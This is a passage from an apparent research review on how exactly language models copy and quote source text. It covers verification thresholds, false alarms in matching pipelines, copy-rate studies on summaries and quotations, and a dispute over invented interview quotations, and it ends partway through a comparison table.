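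*A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) uses edit distance. It accepts a returned span if the number of token edits is at most 15% of the span's length and no more than ten. If each word counts as one token, this rule accepts both misleading versions in the table and rejects both faithful ones. The rule is meant to find the passage the model was trying to copy, so accepting a misleading version is a risk only if the program then keeps the model's wording. Using the source's own wording restores the "not".

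The threshold of 0.6 in Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, is harder to interpret. OpenNovelty is a system that helps reviewers judge whether a research paper's contributions are new. When its model finds that an earlier paper undermines a claim of novelty, it must quote both papers, and a program checks the quotations. The program looks for parts of each quotation, called anchors, and counts an anchor as found if at least 60% of its tokens match. It then calculates:

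$$\text{confidence} = 0.7c + 0.3h$$

Here *c* is the average share of matching tokens in the anchors the program found, and *h* is the share of all anchors that it found. If matched anchors lie more than 300 tokens apart, the program halves the result. It accepts a quotation if its confidence is above 0.6.

A quotation assembled from distant parts of a paper always fails, because halving limits its score to 0.5. But the rest of the formula is very lenient. Suppose a quotation has ten anchors, one copied perfectly and nine invented. The average *c* leaves out the nine failures, so it is 1, and *h* is 0.1. As printed, the formula gives 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73, and the quotation passes.

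The sentence without "not" passes too. Even if the program treats it as one anchor and counts only the longest unbroken run, six of the nine words match and the confidence is 0.77.

Zhang and colleagues describe OpenNovelty's check as conservative. If no quotation passes, the system automatically withdraws its finding that an earlier paper undermines the claim, and they accept that this will lose some correct findings. The policy is cautious about unsupported criticism of a paper's authors, but its test lets heavily altered quotations through. The system also uses this test to report overlapping text between papers. A model labels some overlaps as direct copying, although the program may have verified only 60% of the tokens.

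Searching for short word sequences can be even looser. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's novels, searches for four-word fragments to check quotations from the King James Bible. How strict this is depends on how many fragments must match. The drug sentence without "not" contains six overlapping four-word fragments, and three of them occur in the original, so the sentence passes if the program accepts one match but fails if it requires all six.

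*TimeStampEval* (2025), which locates quotations in transcripts, uses a low threshold more safely, only to select excerpts for a language model to check. Its program keeps up to three sentences that score above 70%, searches the joined transcript for shorter quotations, and passes the resulting excerpts to the model for a final decision. When checking quotations, approximate matching is best used this way, to find the passage for someone to compare, because a high score alone doesn't make the quotation exact.

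Scoring by meaning would not remove the need for that comparison. *ResearchQA* considered comparing embeddings, as BERTScore does, but decided against it. An invented quotation on the right topic can have an embedding close to that of a real passage, so it might pass the check.

### False alarms

Before anyone treats failed quotations as inventions, they should check whether the program searched the same text that the model read. In the climate study, it did not. The extracting model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the original PDFs, but the program searched text that a different system, olmOCR 2, had produced from them. The two systems often rendered tables and figures differently. Acharya and colleagues report the share of passages that failed, with and without this material:

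| Threshold | All evidence | Without tables and figures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.74% | 1.44% |
| 75% | 6.79% | 1.04% |
| 70% | 6.14% | 0.63% |

The failure rate here depends much more on which evidence is included than on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 70% reduces the rate by 1.6 percentage points, while leaving out tables and figures at the 80% threshold reduces it by 6.3 points.

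Acharya and colleagues call all of these failures hallucinations, but the test shows only that the program could not find a close enough match in the paper. For example, the program rejected the evidence for a statement that a weather model has 137 levels, although the statement was plausible and its wording resembled the paper's. The lower numbers cover only running text, so they don't measure how many of the passages from tables and figures were accurate.

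Storage can cause false alarms, as Wang's species records show. A language model read short Chinese descriptions of about 410,000 species and extracted traits such as size and preferred temperature, with a quotation for each. Of the 5,427,588 quotations in the finished collection, 90.12% matched the descriptions exactly and 536,231 did not.

One trait, a species' status under the CITES treaty on wildlife trade, accounts for 37% of the failures. Its evidence often came from a separate database field that the search did not cover. Excluding this trait raises the match rate to 93.49%. Quotation marks caused other failures. The database stores the descriptions in JSON, a data format that puts a backslash before each straight double quotation mark inside a text. The model's quotations had no backslashes, so any quotation containing such a mark failed to match, even if the model had copied it perfectly.

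These explanations may not account for all the failures. Wang's records mark about 246,000 quotations as coming from the separate fields. Even if all of them failed, more than half of the failures would have another cause, and Wang does not count how many were due to quotation marks.

The match rate also doesn't measure how often the model quoted correctly, because Wang's pipeline had already rejected any record whose quotation it couldn't find in the description. It rejected 1,025,226 records this way. Wang gives this as 9.46% of all candidates, but that total includes 4.1 million cases in which the model gave no value. About 15% of the values that the model did propose failed the check.

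Yet almost 10% of the quotations that passed this filter failed the later search. Both searches were supposed to look for exact matches in the same descriptions, so they must have differed in what text they searched or how they processed it. A simple precaution is to run the checking program on a few dozen sentences copied directly from the source text and confirm that all of them pass. Some should contain quotation marks, line breaks and material from tables. The test should also include an empty quotation, because many programming languages treat an empty string as present in every text. Wang's collection contains 62,293 records without a quotation, even though the filter was meant to require one.

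### Reviewing what remains

After these corrections, a reviewer can sort the remaining failures into format changes, paraphrases and inventions. The reviewer needs to see the quotation next to the closest passage, preferably with the differences marked. For the altered drug sentence, the program would mark the missing "not". It could also list differences in negations, numbers and units first, because small changes to these are especially likely to alter the meaning.

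The reviewer should judge how each difference affects the meaning. A quotation that drops "not" from a source sentence contains no invented words, so someone looking only for added material could mistake it for a light edit. The reviewer should count it as an invention rather than a faithful paraphrase, because the source never made that statement.

A language model can do this sorting if it is given the source passage. In the climate study, a judging model rated 835 of the 1,014 statements removed by the evidence check as correct, but it was given only each statement and the evidence returned by the extracting model, not the paper. If the extracting model had invented a passage to fit its statement, the judge could have approved both, so these ratings don't establish that the check was much too strict.

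In *VetScore*, Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the unmatched excerpts and classed most of them as format changes or faithful paraphrases. It was also one of the six models that had produced the excerpts, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Sorting by a model can still give a rough idea of how common each outcome is. But for a single quotation in a medical or legal document, where one lost word can reverse the meaning, a person should compare the quotation with the source.

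## How often models copy when asked for a summary made of source sentences

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to give an exact-copy rate for extractive summaries by a current language model. The best-known experiment on the task, from 2023, scored ChatGPT's extracts against reference summaries instead of the source texts. Other researchers have compared model outputs with their sources, but most asked for something else, such as a list of research challenges or an ordinary summary. Their results can't replace the missing rate, but they give some idea of what it depends on.

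### The 2023 test of ChatGPT

Zhang and colleagues, whose study supplied the Wallenda example, tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. They took documents from four collections that come with reference summaries: CNN/DailyMail and XSum (news), PubMed (scientific papers) and Reddit (social media posts). They report sampling 1,000 documents from each test set, although they give the size of the Reddit test set as 645. The request read:

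> Please extract sentences as the summary. The summary should contain *m* sentences.

The number *m* was two for XSum and Reddit, three for CNN/DailyMail and six for PubMed. Nothing in the prompt asked for unchanged wording.

For comparison, the researchers used published results from MatchSum, a system trained to select sentences. They scored summaries with ROUGE and with G-EVAL, a method in which a language model rates a summary. The rater was again gpt-3.5-turbo, so it rated its own summaries. The rating prompt defined consistency as factual agreement with the reference summary and did not include the source text. The table gives the ROUGE-1 score, which counts shared single words, followed by the G-EVAL rating.

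| Documents | MatchSum | ChatGPT, extracting | ChatGPT, extracting, with three examples | ChatGPT, writing its own summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 44.41 / 3.28 | 39.25 / 3.24 | 42.38 / 3.30 | 38.48 / 3.46 |
| XSum | 24.86 / 2.60 | 19.85 / 2.67 | 17.49 / 2.69 | 26.30 / 3.47 |
| Reddit | 25.09 / 1.82 | 21.40 / 1.87 | 22.32 / 1.83 | 24.64 / 2.43 |
| PubMed | 41.21 / 2.03 | 36.15 / 2.12 | 36.78 / 2.14 | 36.05 / 2.70 |

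When ChatGPT was given no examples, its extracts scored 4 to 5 points below MatchSum's on ROUGE-1. The G-EVAL ratings of ChatGPT's extracts were slightly higher than MatchSum's on three of the four collections and slightly lower on CNN/DailyMail.

None of these numbers measures whether ChatGPT copied its sentences exactly. A small alteration can even raise ROUGE-1. For example, dropping "Tough challenge:" from the Wallenda story raises it slightly, because the reference summary doesn't contain those two words.

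The XSum results suggest that the word "extract" had some effect. The human-written XSum summaries reword the articles heavily, so a system that reuses article sentences scores badly against them. ChatGPT scored 26.30 when it wrote its own summaries and 19.85 when told to extract. The drop is consistent with a switch to using the articles' sentences, but ChatGPT had also received a different instruction about length. An extract with a light edit in every sentence would have scored about the same as a verbatim one.

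### Examples in the prompt

Examples might help a model copy because they show what an extract looks like. Zhang and colleagues added three documents with good extracts to the prompt, then asked the model to "summarize" the new document. The request itself no longer used the word "extract", though the prompt still called the examples extractive.

The examples raised the ROUGE-1 score by 3.1 points on CNN/DailyMail and by less than one point on Reddit and PubMed, but lowered it by 2.4 points on XSum. In another version, people also wrote a reason for each example, and the model had to explain its own choice. This raised the XSum score to 20.37, slightly above the score without examples.

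The news results probably come from far fewer than 1,000 articles. An appendix to the paper reports a trial with different numbers of examples, using only 50 documents from each news collection. For both collections, the trial's ROUGE scores with three examples match the main results to two decimal places.

*OrderSum* (2025) reports a later test of GPT-4o, also with three examples in the prompt. GPT-4o reached a ROUGE-1 score of 38.16 on CNN/DailyMail, against ChatGPT's 42.38, and scored slightly lower than a program that copies the first three sentences of each article. The researchers say they could not obtain results comparable to those from 2023. So it is doubtful that examples improve the choice of sentences as much as the first study suggested, and neither set of scores shows whether they improve the copying.

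### A preference for early sentences

Zhang and colleagues also found that ChatGPT drew more heavily on the beginning of CNN/DailyMail articles than a program that picked the sentences closest to the reference summary, and the examples strengthened this tendency. To plot the positions, the researchers must have matched the returned sentences to article sentences, but they don't explain how or say how many matched exactly.

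Language models may rely on superficial features, such as position, when choosing sentences. News articles are a poor test of this because journalists usually put the most important facts first, so a model that selects important sentences would make similar choices to one that selects early sentences.

Cao and colleagues separated the two explanations in their study of company financial reports. They traced each summary's near-verbatim sentences back to the report. More than 60% of GPT-4's material came from the first fifth of the report and less than 10% from the middle. They then shuffled the paragraphs and asked for new summaries.

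With the shuffled reports, the two Claude 2 models drew evenly on all parts of the text. Much of what they chose came from near the beginning of the original reports, so they seem to have selected important material wherever it appeared. GPT-4 still favoured the beginning, even though the shuffling had put that material there by chance. The GPT-4 result comes from only 100 reports, and all three models date from 2023, but a user who wants extracts from all of a long document still has reason to check which parts the model drew on.

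### Extracts compared with the source

Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen (2023), in *Mapping the Challenges of HCI*, measured exact copying. They had GPT-3.5 extract research challenges from the 879 papers of a 2023 conference on human-computer interaction (HCI). The model received each paper in batches of up to 90 sentences and returned 34,638 challenges in total. They used embeddings to pair each challenge with the most similar sentence in its paper.

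Only 8.8% of the challenges were identical to the paired sentence, but ROUGE-L was 0.66 and BERTScore was 0.94. GPT-3.5 therefore stayed close to the papers' content but usually changed the wording.

The prompt told the model to "extract challenges" and list them one per line but did not mention sentences or exact wording, so the other 91% can't fairly be counted as failures to follow an extractive instruction. A paper may also describe a problem over several sentences without stating it in one, and then the model has to write the statement itself.

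The exact-match score also misses some real copying. One challenge in the final list, "power dynamics embedded in corporately controlled data", appears word for word in the paper, but it does not count as a match because it is only the end of a longer sentence. Letter case may have caused more mismatches. The researchers converted the papers to lower case before giving them to the model, but many of the published challenges begin with a capital. Unless the comparison ignored case, a sentence copied exactly except for an added capital would not have matched.

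In a second step, GPT-4 received the list of challenges for each paper, with instructions to remove duplicates and keep the five most important. Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen report that it copied 4,333 statements verbatim and altered 60, a copying rate of 98.6%. But the exact-match rate for the same step in their table of scores is only 45.7%, and they do not explain the difference. The average edit distance in the table is about two, so most mismatches were probably tiny, and a bullet or list number in front of a statement would be enough to cause one.

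If the higher figure is right, copying was nearly perfect in the second step and rare in the first. GPT-4 was the stronger model, which may explain part of the gap, but its task was also much easier to do by copying because every list item was already a short, complete statement. In the first step, the model had to decide what counted as a challenge, where it began and ended, and how to express it on one line.

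Even when the passage exists in the source, a model can come very close without copying it exactly. *What Are the Facts?* (Bendová, Knap and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the description of the offence from Slovak criminal verdicts. Of 100 outputs compared with the originals, 26 were identical and another 71 were 95% to 99% similar. These were single passages, not summaries, and they averaged 1,257 characters, which gives far more chances for a copying error than one sentence does.

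### Copying without being asked

Models also copy when asked for an ordinary summary, so a high exact-copy rate would not prove that a model had followed an instruction to copy. In the financial-report study, Cao and colleagues told the models only to "Summarize the following report", but about a third of the summary sentences by Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, and 41.5% of those by Claude 2.1, counted as extractive.

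The exact-copy rates must be lower, perhaps by a lot, because the study's threshold also accepted altered sentences, including paraphrases. For example, one summary says that restaurant revenues "come from food and beverage sales at company-operated restaurants", where the source report says "consist of sales of food and beverages in company-operated restaurants".

Question answering produces similar overlap. In *HAGRID* (Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 used a few Wikipedia passages to answer each question. The prompt asked for "a brief answer" with references to the passages. Fragment coverage was mostly between 0.5 and 1.0, while density varied more. The researchers conclude that the answers are mostly extractive.

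Coverage in that range is weak evidence of copying, since even the human-written news summaries in *SCURank* averaged 0.81. One of HAGRID's examples shows that an answer can reuse the source's words and still depart from its meaning. GPT-3.5 wrote that Octavia Butler's novel *Patternmaster* was "the first installment" in its series. According to the cited passage, it was the first novel but became "the last installment in the series' internal chronology". The human annotators still marked the answer as supported.

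Other summaries contain very little copied text. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open-weight models, including Llama 4 and Qwen3, summarise 35,621 scientific abstracts. Between 88% and 93% of the trigrams in the models' summaries were new, compared with 95% in summaries by researchers. The researchers' figure may be higher partly because they could draw on the full papers, while the models saw only the abstracts.

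The task discouraged copying. The abstracts averaged 192 words and the human summaries 25, so there was seldom room for several full sentences. The prompt also contained five human-written summaries as examples. These conditions differ so much from those in the financial study that the results are weak evidence about whether newer models copy less than older ones.

The GDELT Project's *Experiments In Meme Tracking*, a blog post about summarising news, contains a case at the other extreme. Testers asked Google's Bison model to summarise a CNN article about a Russian warship in one paragraph, and they describe the result as copied directly, with only some sentences removed. One version of the summary begins with a statement that the warship fired warning shots and boarded a cargo ship, "according to Russia's Defense Ministry". Another version has the same sentence without those words, which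 presents the ministry's account as fact. At least one of the two versions must therefore differ from the article's sentence.

With the same prompt, Bison copied far less from a second CNN article. The test covered only a few articles, so it can't show how often the model copies. But because copying can vary this much between documents, a fair test has to use the same documents with and without the instruction.

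### What the instruction changes

Two studies varied how much they asked models to copy. Both used a collection of news articles and meeting transcripts for which people had written summaries with "normal", "high" or "full" extractiveness. In the human-written news summaries, the average share of words taken from the source rose from 85% for "normal" to 90% for "high" and 99.7% for "full".

Roy and Mishra (2024), in *One Arrow, Many Targets*, gave the same three levels to two small models, one based on Llama 3.1 and the other a version of Mistral:

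| Requested extractiveness | Llama: coverage | Llama: density | Mistral: coverage | Mistral: density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 | 3.09 | 0.87 | 4.76 |
| High | 0.91 | 3.02 | 0.88 | 5.16 |
| Full | 0.92 | 6.47 | 0.87 | 4.82 |

Prompting for full extractiveness hardly changed Mistral's output. It doubled Llama's density to 6.47, but that is far below the value of about 20 that would result from copying 20-word sentences separately.

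The result for full extractiveness is also based on few requests. Llama's average density over all requests was 3.31, which implies only about one request in fifteen was for full copying. The requests at each level probably also used different articles, which may account for some of the change in density.

Training the models on the human summaries did not make them follow the labels reliably. Llama's density rose to 119 for "full" but also to 43 for "normal", so the model now copied long stretches whichever label it was given. Mistral's density fell at all three levels and was lowest for "full".

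Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) tested larger models in *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models* and gave them up to 20 attempts. They turned the labels into targets of 85%, 90% and 100% of words reused from the source, and accepted a summary within five percentage points of the target. For the news articles with a target of 100%, GPT-4o failed 78.4% of the time, GPT-3.5 94.6% and Llama 3 70B 2.7%. These percentages correspond to 29, 35 and 1 failures out of 37.

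Any model could have met this target by copying a few sentences from the article. GPT-4o's failures therefore show that it didn't do this, even after repeated feedback that its summary had missed the target, but they don't show that it was unable to. The target was a percentage of words, and GPT-4o may not have inferred that copying whole sentences would meet it.

Results with more detailed feedback support this reading. Ryu and colleagues explained to each model how to measure the share of reused words, and told it to work out why its last attempt had failed before trying again. GPT-4o then met the 100% target for all the news articles, after about two rounds of revision on average. GPT-3.5 still failed on two thirds of them.

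Even a summary that passes this test may not be an extract, because the target doesn't account for word order. The study shows that the form of the instruction can matter a great deal, but it doesn't give an exact-copy rate.

In the blog post on Bison, the testers tried the opposite instruction. They told the model to summarise an article from the Russian broadcaster RT "in your own words", and then added "Do not copy any of the text". They reported that the summaries were still almost entirely copied. If the model typically does this, it would probably also score well on a test of extraction, but mostly because it copies regardless of the instruction.

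### The comparison that is missing

To measure what an extractive instruction changes, a researcher would have to give one model the same documents with and without it. If *r* is the exact-copy rate for a document *d*, and there are *N* documents, the effect is the average difference:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\left(r_d^{\text{with}} - r_d^{\text{without}}\right)$$

Three prompts would be more informative than two. The first could ask for a three-sentence summary, and the second could ask the model to extract three sentences, as in the 2023 study. The third could also demand exact wording, such as the instruction in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) to keep each selected sentence "EXACTLY as it appears (verbatim)". Comparing results from the second and third prompts would show whether the word "extract" is enough to make models copy sentences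 unchanged.

All three prompts should specify the same number of sentences, because length affects how much a model can copy. The model settings should also stay the same, and each prompt should be run several times on each document. With 500 documents, a measured exact-copy rate of 95% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, even if the three sentences in each extract were always all exact copies or all inexact.

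Suppose the copying rate were 5% for an ordinary summary request, 70% when the prompt said "extract" and 98% when it said "verbatim". A user would then know that "verbatim" was worth adding. If the rates were 90%, 92% and 93%, the model would be copying mostly regardless of the wording, and a better prompt would fix few of the remaining errors.

Zhang and colleagues nearly made this comparison in 2023. They ran gpt-3.5-turbo on the same four collections with an extractive and an abstractive prompt, though only the extractive prompt specified the number of sentences. If they kept the outputs, a text search could still give the exact-copy rates for both prompts.

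## How often models quote and copy passages exactly

Researchers have measured exact copying in recent models for quotations, but not for extractive summaries. Three studies from August to October 2026 compared model outputs with the source text character by character. Their results ranged from every quotation matching to only 6% of answers being correct. Much of this gap comes from differences between the tasks. In two of the studies, the model chose which words to quote, and any passage that matched the source counted as a success. In the third, each request had one correct answer, and the model also had to start, stop and format its copy as the researchers expected.

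The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, so the rates do not cover later releases.

### Quotations from clinical guidelines

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues gave fourteen models 222 questions on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and heart disease prevention. GPT-4o mini had written three questions from each of 74 subsections of four American guidelines: one asking for a fact, one about an invented patient and one about how to discuss treatment with a patient. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a short verbatim quotation for each clinical claim.

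The table's first two columns of figures are percentages of quotations, and the last two are percentages of claims. A quotation is "verified" if it matches text in the cited section, whether the match is exact, normalised or elided.

| Model | Exact quotations | Verified quotations | Claims with a verified quotation | Claims fully supported by verified quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 |
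| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 66.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 97.9 | 33.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 98.9 | 94.5 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.6 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.0 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 72.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 90.2 | 36.3 |
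| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5 | 94.5 | 96.5 | 60.3 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 61.7 | 78.8 | 55.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8 | 66.2 | 36.3 | 13.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 69.0 | 56.5 | 24.9 |

Eleven of the fourteen models almost always quoted real text. Gemini 3.8 Flash copied all 682 of its quotations exactly, although with a sample of that size its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The three lowest-scoring models are all small.

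Some figures in the third column are low partly because of where the model put its quotations. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its quotations at the end of its answer, but a quotation counted only towards the claim just before it. When Zhang and colleagues let each quotation cover up to five preceding claims, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with a verified quotation rose from 36% to 63%.

When Zhang and colleagues reran every model twice on the same questions, each model's share of claims with a verified quotation varied by less than four percentage points.

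However, the conditions were favourable, because the guidelines contained an answer to every question and the quotations were short, averaging 108 to 208 characters depending on the model. The rates therefore don't show how well these models would copy a page-long clause. GPT-4o had also transcribed the guidelines' tables and figures into plain text, so a quotation from a table could match the transcription perfectly and still differ from the published guideline.

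### Exact quotations that support only part of a claim

The last column of the table shows that a model can quote accurately without fully supporting most of its claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether the verified quotations supported every point in each claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a verified quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1%.

In most of the remaining cases, the quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin daily "from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. A clinician checking this answer would have to open the guideline to confirm when treatment should start.

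Opus 5 wrote many long claims, which are harder to support with a short quotation, but length explains only part of the gap. Among claims of fewer than 25 words that had a verified quotation, 59% of Opus 5's had full support, compared with 81% of GPT-5.4's.

The missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had read. DeepSeek V4 Flash searched those sections for passages that would complete the partly supported claims, and a program checked that the passages were genuine. Adding these passages raised the share of Opus 5's claims with full support to 85.1%.

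The original prompt asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage", which may have contributed to the problem. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a verbatim passage that supported every point of the claim. The quotations became about 27% longer on average, and the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4.

Most models still copied about as accurately as before. But the share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with a verified quotation fell from 36% to 21%, mainly because it attached quotations to fewer claims.

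The support figures are less certain than the match rates because they depend on a model's judgement. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims themselves and agreed with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 91% and 89% of them. Grok 4.3 was stricter, finding full support for 30% of Opus 5's claims with verified quotations, compared with DeepSeek's 38%. By either model's count, most of these claims went beyond what the quotations showed.

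### Excerpts from veterinary research

*VetScore* is a harder test of quotation because the models had to quote from up to ten full research articles at once. Kartáč and colleagues drew 67 questions from the records of a veterinary question-answering service and gave them to six models. Each answer contained about 31 excerpts, averaging 128 characters. The prompt told the models to quote text from the source and give the line numbers, but did not use the word "verbatim".

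The first column below counts excerpts that appear exactly on the cited lines. The other four columns add up to all of a model's excerpts. The last three are differences between the study's cumulative rates, and they depend on how Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the unmatched excerpts.

| Model | Exact, on the cited lines | Found anywhere in the article, ellipses allowed | Only formatting differs | Faithful paraphrase | Invented or untraceable |
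|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 96.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 90.0% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 95.2% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 89.4% | 1.6% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 59.5% | 2.7% | 23.3% | 14.5% |

The first column understates how accurately some models copied. Another 8% of Mistral Small 4's excerpts appeared word for word elsewhere in the cited article, so the model had copied the words correctly but given the wrong line numbers. The same was true of almost 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's excerpts.

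For every model except Mistral Small 4, more than 80% of the excerpts that the program could not find were faithful paraphrases or differed only in format. Mistral Small 4's figure was 64%, and it invented all or part of about one excerpt in seven.

Even a low rate of invention can affect many answers if each contains many quotations. GPT-5.4 supplied about 52 excerpts per answer, so a 0.7% rate means roughly one invented or untraceable excerpt for every three answers. Mistral Small 4 produced between four and five per answer.

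### How clearly the prompt asks for exact wording

Both studies tested GPT-5.4, and 94% of its quotations were exact in the guideline test but only 80% in the veterinary one. Much of the difference comes from ellipses, which GPT-5.4 often used in the veterinary study. Ellipses had almost no effect on its results in the guideline test, where the prompt required a short verbatim passage instead of just telling the model to quote.

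A third study, *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), tested whether models could extract parents' concerns from ten interview transcripts. Its instruction was even weaker. Models were told to draw the concerns from the parent's own words, but not that the wording had to stay the same. After normalising spacing and Unicode forms, a program searched for each quotation in the transcript.

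47% of GPT-5.4's quotations and 41% of Gemini 3 Flash's matched. Both figures rose to 59% when the program also ignored punctuation. The other quotations are not necessarily all errors, because "own words" could be read as permission to tidy up spoken language.

GPT-5.4's results across the three studies suggest that clearly demanding verbatim text helps. But DeepSeek V3.2 did better on the interviews, where 95% of its quotations matched, than in the veterinary study. The interview results also come from very few quotations, as the percentages are consistent with totals of 32 for GPT-5.4 and 20 for DeepSeek. The three studies also used different documents and matching rules, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from the prompt.

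### Passages with one correct answer

In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the guideline study, built a benchmark of requests for one particular passage. It has four tasks:

- **Contracts (141 tests):** return several named clauses with their headings, as a JSON object.
- **Scientific articles (145 tests):** return a passage on a particular method or finding, given its section and opening words.
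- **Code (229 tests):** explain a block of Python code briefly, then quote it exactly.
- **Random strings (250 tests):** reproduce a long, randomly generated key.

The score is exact match (EM), the percentage of outputs identical to the expected text. Before comparing the two, the researchers removed blank lines and spaces at the beginning and end. For code, they also ignored differences in spacing, such as a uniform shift in indentation. Any other difference made the answer wrong.

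The study tested three small open-weight models and three models available through their developers' online services. It also fine-tuned the small models, which means training them further on examples of each task.

| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7 | 68.3 | 54.1 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 77.2 | 80.3 | 67.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 19.1 | 41.4 | 96.1 | 42.8 |
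| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.3 | 80.0 | 65.5 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.8 | 80.0 | 90.8 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.0 | 77.2 | 97.4 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 90.1 | 84.8 | 97.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 96.5 | 94.5 | 97.8 | 90.0 |
| Ministral-8B, fine-tuned | 98.6 | 92.4 | 99.6 | 98.0 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro reproduced 248 of the 250 random strings, and 99% of its quotations in the guideline study were verbatim, but it returned only 79 of the 141 contract answers correctly. A model that can copy a long string of meaningless characters should also be able to copy the words of a contract, so its low score on contracts must come largely from something other than an inability to copy.

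### What an exact-match score penalises

In the contract task, a model has to find the right clauses, include their headings, stop where each one ends and put everything into the requested format. A mistake in any clause makes the whole answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues print an example that requires four clauses. If a model returned each clause correctly 87% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right 57% of the time.

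JSON makes exact copying harder because it requires a backslash before each double quotation mark and `\n` in place of each line break. A small test in *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026) suggests that this can matter a great deal. The same content came back exactly in nine of nine cases when it was placed between marker lines, but in none of nine when it had to be in quotation marks or JSON. The sample is too small to give a general rate, but the result is a reason to test the output format as well as the model when exact text is needed.

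The expected answer can be questionable. In the printed contract example, a document number from the page footer interrupts a sentence about legal representations, and the expected answer includes that number. A model that left it out would fail, although a lawyer would probably prefer its version.

The printed article example has the opposite problem. The source sentence ends with a reference number in brackets, but the expected answer omits it, so a verbatim copy would count as wrong. If many test items share this flaw, the scores on articles understate how well the models copied. Fine-tuning might then have raised those scores partly by teaching models to leave out reference numbers.

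The wording of the request also affects the scores, but not in a consistent direction. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with two rewordings of the prompt for each of the three practical tasks. On articles, the score was 77% with the original prompt, 78% with one rewording and 56% with the other, which is 31 fewer correct answers out of 145 than with the original. On code, the score fell from 80% to 71% with one rewording and rose to 90% with the other. The contract score stayed between 15% and 16%.

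By contrast, adding randomness to the model's choice of words hardly changed its scores on these tasks. Running the same prompt again is therefore unlikely to fix many of the errors.

### What fine-tuning reveals about the low scores

Fine-tuning on only 658 examples raised Qwen3-4B's score on contracts from 6% to 90%. A gain this large from so few examples suggests that the original model could already copy most of the text but did not return it in the expected form. The examples showed it which headings to include, where a clause ends and how to write the JSON.

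The results on random strings support this explanation. Fine-tuning on that task raised Qwen3-4B's score only from 54% to 56%. Since similar training did little to improve its copying of long strings, the improvement on contracts probably did not come mainly from better copying. The random strings probably also contain more difficult sequences than contract text, which would explain how the fine-tuned model could reach 90% on contracts and still fail on almost half of the keys.

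By contrast, Ministral-8B's score on random strings rose from 43% to 98% with fine-tuning. The model may have learned to copy more reliably, but it may also have learned what to include, since a key file has opening and closing lines that a user might or might not want. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to count how many wrong answers had the wrong passage, the wrong boundaries, changed characters or only a faulty format.

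The fine-tuned models were tested on contracts from the same collection as their training contracts, with the same kind of request. Their scores are therefore encouraging for similar requests, but do not show that the models would do equally well with a different type of document or a different definition of a clause.

### The dispute over interview quotations

Researchers who analyse interviews quote participants as evidence, so an invented quotation can undermine a whole study. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's Copilot chatbot on thematic analysis, in which a researcher labels passages and groups the labels into broader themes. The test used five open datasets that human researchers had already analysed.

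Jowsey and colleagues classed a quotation as modified if some words had changed but the message was the same, and as fabricated if all or part of it did not exist in the data. More than half of Copilot's quotations were modified or fabricated, while the human researchers' quotations were typically correct.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, replied that the experiment's design was at fault, and reanalysed one of the five datasets with a different model and procedure. The dataset contains interviews with 12 parents and 21 practitioners about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder. The table compares the two tests on this dataset, using De Paoli's account of the earlier one.

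| | Jowsey and colleagues | De Paoli |
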